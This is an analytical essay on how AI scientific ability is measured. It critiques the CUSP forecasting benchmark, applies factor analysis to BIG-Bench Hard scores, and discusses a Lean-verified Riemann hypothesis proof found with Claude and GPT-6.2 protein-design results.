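For a wrong date, the score falls exponentially with the error. If the prediction is d months out, it earns exp(−0.1d), which is 1 for the right month, 0.55 for an error of six months and 0.30 for a year. A grading model scores the proposed solutions out of 10. The table covers only advances that appeared after each model's training data ended:

| Model | Feasibility | Mechanism | Solution | Timing |
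|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.0 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.0 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.2 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.3 | 0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.9 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | | |

Models did well at choosing the mechanism, and newer models did much better than older ones. None did meaningfully better than a coin toss at judging feasibility. Wu and colleagues conclude that scientific reasoning does not reliably carry over to forecasting.

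The feasibility result is weaker evidence than it looks. For more than half of these questions, GPT-4o altered the paper's claim so that the abstract no longer supported it, and the official answer became "no". But a claim may be true even if one abstract doesn't support it. For example, a paper on metal catalysts reported that interactions between metal atoms outweigh the effects of the surface beneath them. The altered question was whether researchers would show this for particles smaller than 2 nanometres. GPT-5.4 found the paper through a web search and answered "yes". The official answer was "no", although that size limit isn't in the abstract.

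Wu and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 search the web without restrictions on a sample of 500 advances, so that it could read about results that had already appeared. It then chose the right mechanism 96% of the time but scored only 60% on feasibility. Questions that a model can't answer with the paper available are a poor test of forecasting. Human reviewers checked the questions on 200 advances and agreed with 86% to 97% of those Grok-3 had kept, with the lowest agreement on mechanism and the highest on timing. But the written criteria concern whether the abstract supports a claim, so this check would not reveal an altered claim that happens to be true.

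The timing scores have a similar problem. Models tended to predict dates that were too late, by a median of four months for Llama 3.3 and 26 months for GPT-4o, but CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. If ten comparable advances each had a small chance of arriving by then and one did, only that one enters the test. A sensible forecaster who expected all ten around 2028 would look too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues also report that always guessing the average date of the advances beats every model, but no forecaster could have known that average in advance.

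The comparison with people is more persuasive. On 100 advances in AI, people and GPT-4o received the same background documents from before each result:

| | Feasibility | Mechanism | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 40.0% | 0.54 |

The people did well above chance on feasibility, so at least the questions about AI contain information a forecaster can use. But GPT-4o was the weakest of the six models on timing and solutions, and it is far behind current ones. The people also took part after many of the results had appeared, and although they were told to skip any they recognised, a half-remembered headline could still have helped. A comparison with GPT-5.4 on questions about future events would be much stronger evidence.

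Models do better at predicting steady trends. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues asked the six models what the best HLE score with tools would be in October. Their predictions ranged from 68% to 75% and averaged 71.4%, with GPT-5.4 predicting 74%. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2%, announced in November, was close to all of these. But a laboratory choosing an experiment needs to judge whether a particular drug will work, which is a different skill from extending a curve.

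### Treating scores as abilities

If exam scores and research scores both depend on one scientific ability, they should rise and fall together across models more than general improvement would explain. Kearns developed a way to test this kind of claim, using results from 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include following a chain of logic, detecting sarcasm and answering questions about a table of penguins.

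The method is factor analysis, which psychologists use to look for a few hidden abilities behind many test scores. It assumes that

B = L × F + E

where B holds every model's score on every task, F holds each model's level of each hidden ability, L records how much each task depends on each ability, and E is error specific to one task. If arithmetic and algebra scores move together, for example, the analysis attributes both to one hidden ability.

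In the simplest version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. Kearns argues that this factor mostly reflects the number of parameters, because bigger models do better on nearly everything. Earlier researchers had interpreted such a factor as general intelligence. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the pattern.

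Kearns then built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its hidden abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. It produced three main factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns links these to simple listing, reasoning with common sense, and keeping track of many steps. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the separation came from the curve.

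The method also predicted performance on a task left out of the analysis, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.47 for its closest rival, but the difference was not statistically significant. Predictions based on model size alone had an average error of 3.56.

None of the study's 19 tasks is a science exam, so it doesn't show what GPQA or HLE measures. It does show that larger models also get better at detecting sarcasm, so rising scores on both exams are weak evidence for a separate ability called scientific reasoning. To establish that such an ability exists, researchers would have to show that exam scores predict research scores better than scores on unrelated tests do.

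The available comparisons suggest that scores on science questions are only loosely linked to the ability to do research. Models near the top of GPQA's scale scored about 60 out of 100 on SciDocBench's questions about scientific papers. *Humanity's Last Exam* states that a high score on its test would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but not by itself an ability to do research independently. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* proposes replacing such exams with tests that relax one of their usual limits: text only, easy to grade, quick to do, and easier for experts than for models.

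### Results without an answer key

Some recent work does not use exam questions. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

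This result avoids two weaknesses of the exams. It does not depend on an answer key that could be wrong, because the program accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before. The model also could not have memorised the solution, because nobody had one. The proof shows that a current model, working with an expert, can contribute to research at the highest level, which no score on HLE could show.

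However, one success is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. The model might solve half of the open problems it tries, or one in a thousand. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to choose a list of problems in advance and report every failure, with the time and computing power each attempt used.

It is also hard to measure how much the human contributed. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A proof checker verifies the finished argument but doesn't show who had which idea. If the decisive step was Alpöge's choice of approach, a user without his training might get nowhere with the same model. Giving the same problem to the model alone, and to mathematicians with different levels of experience, would help separate the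 model's contribution from the human's, but once a proof is public, the experiment needs a new problem.

Laboratory tests can show how often a model's designs work. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News put the proportion that bound at 11% in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). At that rate, a laboratory can expect to make and test about nine designs for each one that binds.

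Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so the 11% result is partly due to them. GPT-6.2's contribution would be small if those models reached 10% on the same targets without it, and large if they reached only 1%. Binding is also only an early step towards a useful drug, which must survive in the body and do no harm.

Science Prediction Universe, the benchmark from Tu and colleagues that uses laboratory outcomes, combines some strengths of both approaches. Experimental results determine which answer is right, and the list of tasks is fixed, so a model's failures count as much as its successes. But people chose the experiments and the candidates that the model ranks. A test of the whole research process would also have to score the choice of question, and the value of a question may only become clear years later.
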